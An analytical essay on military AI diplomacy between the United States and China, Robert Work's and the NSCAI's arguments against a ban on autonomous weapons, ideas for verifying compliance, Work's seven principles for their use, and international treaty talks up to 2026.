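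More worrying, China tends to cut off contact when relations are bad, which is when a channel is most needed. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

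Some Chinese observers think the latest arrangements may last longer. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Cold War experience offers some support for this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement less than three weeks after American aircraft mined the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Rules for autonomous boats also have an advantage over a hotline, because once they are in a boat's software, they can work even if Beijing doesn't answer a call.

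Beijing also has doubts. Chinese officials have long said that the best way to avoid incidents near China is for American ships and aircraft to stay away, so they may see rules for safe encounters as a way of making those patrols permanent. China's 2021 position paper on military AI also asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", which is hard to reconcile with Work's view that the United States must win the technology race. The Commerce Department gave Chinese sceptics another reason for doubt when it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.

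Bessent answered that the agreement on human involvement has "nothing to do with competition". That is not fully convincing, because the first AI session was part of a trade negotiation, where either government could use the dialogue as a bargaining chip. Lonergan gives a better reason for China to take part: the talks would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. China has also said it shares some of the same fears. The 2021 paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so Chinese and American officials may have different dangers in mind when they discuss AI's risks.

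The main worry in Washington is that safety talks will cause the United States to lose its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails for that reason, even as he agreed to the incident channel. Comparing test methods could also teach China something useful about American models. The commission's reasoning about permissive action links suggests that a method is a good candidate for sharing if it prevents accidents without making the rival's system much more capable, and incident notification easily meets that standard.

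Continuing the talks also has support in Congress. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called in November for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, as DiMolfetta and Robles (2026) report in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*.

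A shared fear of hacking could keep the dialogue going, but it would not produce rules for armed boats. The unfinished military memorandum may be a better place for those rules. The officers negotiating it already deal with encounters between ships and aircraft, and they could add uncrewed vessels without waiting for Bessent and He to agree on AI in general.

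## What does Work think arms control for AI can and cannot achieve?

Work expects less of arms control, which would restrict the weapons themselves, than of rules for encounters at sea, which would leave every navy free to build whatever autonomous boats it liked. He and the commission both opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He would consider limits on machines that could order a strike by themselves, and the commission left room for other narrow limits once governments could verify compliance. For most autonomous weapons, Work would rather persuade militaries to follow common principles for using them.

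### The case against a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has called for a treaty since about 2013. It listed 30 countries in favour by January 2021, according to *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). NSCAI rejected the idea because governments had not agreed on a definition, nobody could check compliance, and Russia and China would probably violate a treaty.

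Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The commissioners doubted that anyone could write a clear definition of autonomous weapons that did not also cover weapons the United States already had. Work's CNAS paper gives the example of CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that was anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it released a homing torpedo without human approval. Work says it had the attributes of an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon does not officially count it as one because its directive on autonomy excludes mines.

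Negotiators have solved similar problems before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions defines the weapons it bans partly by the number and weight of their bomblets. Inspectors can count and weigh bomblets, but autonomy depends on software. A drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that does not, and an update could quickly turn one into the other.

The commissioners thought that checking a ban would require foreign inspectors to read a weapon's code at short notice. They expected governments to refuse because this would put their weapons' security at risk. Work had raised a related problem a year earlier, in CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020). He said that American satellites could count Soviet bombers and missile silos, but that it is very hard to fly over China and find out what its algorithms are doing.

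The commissioners also predicted that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". A ban would then restrain mainly the countries that obey international law. It could divide the United States from any allies who joined the ban and make it harder for their forces to fight together. China's position gave the commissioners some grounds for suspicion. Beijing had endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but kept the right to develop them. Its 2018 paper described them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which is so narrow that few real systems would qualify.

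Work also objects to a ban on moral grounds. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots 'Unethical' & 'Immoral'* (2019), he accuses the campaign of being willing to sacrifice American troops and civilians to prevent a weapon that "doesn't exist". At a public meeting of the commission in January 2021, he said that autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than people, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

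Work's claim is still a hypothesis, because his best evidence shows that machines are good at hitting targets but not that they are good at choosing them. That evidence is that guided weapons are far more accurate than unguided ones. Half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less.

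The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) argues that a machine that struggles to tell soldiers from civilians cannot estimate either the harm or the advantage, and that weighing them takes human moral judgement. The commissioners agreed that people should do the weighing, but thought a commander could do it before launching the weapon. This answer is convincing when the attack follows within minutes, but weaker when a weapon searches for hours while civilians come and go. The commissioners accepted that a weapon in a city might need fresh authorisation more often than one underwater.

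Work's claim that the weapon does not exist is also hard to reconcile with the CAPTOR mine, which chose its own targets without human supervision. He says the mine was safe because there were no civilian objects around it, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A treaty could impose the same kinds of restrictions on where a weapon operates and what it may attack.

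Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports a ban, told Breaking Defense that Work should propose treaty language that would allow the uses Work considers beneficial and prevent weapons of mass destruction. Russell worries most about cheap drones that could hunt people in swarms. He thinks technology developed for national armies could easily spread to terrorists, and that major powers would never accept low limits on the number of small autonomous weapons if such weapons stayed legal. The commissioners also feared terrorist use, but they preferred to limit the spread of weapons through intelligence sharing, law enforcement and built-in locks. They noted that makeshift weapons built from commercial parts would be especially hard to regulate. A treaty would not stop someone from building a few in a garage, but it might stop factories from making millions. The commission's measures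 do not address state production on that scale.

Work also had a possible financial interest in the subject. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* notes that in 2022 SparkCognition Government Systems, an AI contractor, listed him as its board chair. He had already been making his arguments for years.

### Why ask for a nuclear pledge from governments that break their word?

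Work repeated the commission's nuclear proposal in his own name when he testified to the U.S. House of Representatives on 12 March 2021. He said machines should never be allowed to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and that the United States should discuss this with "all of our rivals". Eleven days earlier, the commission had predicted that China and Russia would make empty promises about autonomous weapons, and nobody could verify a promise to keep machines from ordering nuclear strikes either.

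The best reply is that a promise can hold without inspectors if each side gains from keeping it. States that fear an accidental nuclear war may gain from keeping the nuclear pledge. But if boats that fire at once usually beat boats that wait for permission, a navy would gain by cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons, whatever its rival does. The nuclear pledge also matched existing American policy, so the United States would give up little if the other countries' promises proved false, whereas a ban would have required it to give up weapons.

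This reply does not justify everything the commission wrote. The commissioners argued that a ban would fail to put political pressure on the states most likely to misuse autonomous weapons, yet they wanted an international campaign to condemn Russia and China if they refused the nuclear pledge. They did not explain why condemnation would work for the pledge but not for a ban.

The reply also leaves room for more arms control than the commission recommended. Governments may share an interest in banning some autonomous weapons even if they want to keep others. No army benefits much from a weapon it cannot switch off, and every government has reason to fear swarms of cheap drones in the hands of terrorists or rebels. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objects that the commissioners treated distrust of China and Russia as a reason to race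 ahead. Distrust is a good reason to reject promises that a rival would gain from breaking, but it shouldn't stop governments from looking for ones the rival would want to keep.

Even a sincere nuclear pledge would not address one of Work's main fears. In 2019 he asked his audience to imagine software in a Chinese command centre that concluded the Americans were about to attack and recommended striking first. He called this a "much more difficult problem" than the one the campaign was trying to solve. A human would still give the order, so China would not have broken a promise to keep humans in charge. The software would also be even harder to inspect than a drone, because it would be in a secret building.

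### How could inspectors check a weapon?

Despite its objections, the commission left open "the future possibility of regulating specific types of technologies" if governments could verify the agreement, and asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to lead research on verification. Its one concrete idea was that weapons could keep records of their operations that inspectors could authenticate. A country that suspected a breach could demand a challenge inspection, and inspectors would check some of the records.

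Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, had described a similar system in 2013. Suppose a treaty requires a human to approve every attack on a crewed ship. An armed boat records what its sensors detected, how it classified the target and who approved the shot. Software runs the record through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the record would produce a different string. The navy sends the string to an international body and keeps the record secret. If another country later complains about the attack, inspectors ask for the record, compute its string again and compare the result with the string the navy sent. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the navy sent the string.

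The match does not show that the original record was true or complete. Suppose a navy's boats make 200 attacks, ten of them without the required approval. Inspectors who open 20 records at random have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the navy never recorded those ten attacks, the chance is zero. Inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the number of records with the number of missiles fired, but navies keep the number of missiles fired secret too. A record could also show an approval that an officer gave in half a second without looking at the screen.

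Challenge inspections also have a political weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997 and lets the host cover sensitive equipment. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for one, even though members accused each other of serious violations. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may invite a demand in return.

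Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check compliance with rules on AI systems that run on thousands of advanced chips. They found six largely independent methods that might eventually work, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology has yet to be built or tested. The methods also rely on large data centres being hard to hide. A drone may need only one small chip, so the research does little to overcome the commission's objection to a weapons ban. It could be more useful for an agreement on the large models that might advise a government in a crisis, if states were willing to let monitors into military data centres.

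### Seven principles instead of a treaty

Work published his alternative in the CNAS paper in late April 2021, about eight weeks after the commission reported. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt seven principles for using weapons with autonomous functions, and hoped they would become the basis for international norms. Together they make five demands:

- A human chain of command must govern every use of the weapon. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and that includes switching on a weapon that finds its own targets.
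- People remain responsible for the decision to use force and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine.
- Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about how it performs, what the target is and whether civilians are nearby.
- Once a human has ordered a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it without further supervision, within set limits of space and time.
- Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must investigate any unintended attack on non-combatants.

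Work's main example is the CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003. An aircraft drops a dispenser, which steers itself to a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet. Within seconds of release, each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle and attacks it. A rule that a human must approve every attack would require 40 operators for each bomb, and Work thinks it could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which need no approval after release and kill more bystanders.

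Under his principles, one commander makes one decision about the whole column and answers for the result. Suppose refugees in lorries have joined the column since the last surveillance picture. The skeets may attack the lorries, and investigators would ask whether the commander should have waited for a newer picture. Work would allow a final human check before the dispenser opens, where that is feasible and useful. But a check needs a radio link, which adds cost and which the enemy could jam.

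The CBU-105 is an awkward example because many of the governments Work hoped to persuade had already decided that nobody should use it. It counts as a banned weapon under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than 100 countries have joined and the United States has not.

A larger problem is that the principles apply to one side's attacks, while the commission feared what would happen when two sides' machines met. Suppose a Blue patrol boat and a Red one fire on each other because each has misclassified the other's manoeuvre as an attack. Both commanders may have given lawful orders to defend the fleet, trained properly and studied their own boat's test results, and both boats may have stayed within their limits. The two countries are now shooting at each other even though neither commander has broken any of Work's principles.

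Work's requirement that commanders understand the environment in which a weapon will operate comes closest to covering this case. An opponent's software is part of that environment, but a commander cannot study it in advance. The requirement to act on misbehaviour helps only after something has gone wrong. Work's principles are therefore better suited to protecting civilians than to preventing escalation, and would need additions such as the incidents agreement or the automated tripwires that the commission proposed.

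### Standards and treaty talks since 2021

The commission wanted the United States to develop standards for military AI with its allies and use them to influence other countries. The closest result is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. It isn't legally binding. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their lives and build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Work's principles require action against a misbehaving weapon but don't require an off switch, which would be of little use on a skeet because it flies for only seconds.

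Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It may still make allied weapons safer and give Washington a model to show its rivals, but it does nothing directly about Chinese and Russian testing, which worried the commission most. The United States has since become less enthusiastic about such texts. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding document, but the United States and China declined.

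American policy on autonomous weapons remains close to what Work described. The Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them or require a human in the loop. In early 2026 the Pentagon got into a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

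Supporters of a treaty think national policies are too easy to change. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that "only new international law" could deal with the dangers. She also said in 2021 that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would encourage arms races. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, contrasts the commission's confidence with the warnings of arms control and human rights groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. Work answers that people have to obey those laws and that a commander who misuses a weapon can be punished under existing law, though this is less reassuring when the commander serves a government that does not punish its own soldiers.

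The treaty now has many more supporters. In October 2022 the United States joined 69 other countries in a UN statement that called for "limitations and constraints" on autonomous weapons, though it had opposed a treaty the year before. In December 2023, 152 countries, including the United States, voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, and Russia voted against it. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for another resolution in a General Assembly committee, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

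The CCW talks in Geneva work by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block a treaty by itself. Negotiators have still drafted a text that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would regulate the others. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to start negotiating a treaty based on it. The negotiators were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions, but the largest military powers would probably stay out.

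A text of this kind is much closer to Work's views than the total ban he attacked in 2019. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which supports binding rules, wants limits on the targets an autonomous weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate. Work's principles also require limits on area and time, and he says similar restrictions have kept American autonomous weapons safe. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such limits should be law, and whether a law would be worth having if Russia and China ignored it.
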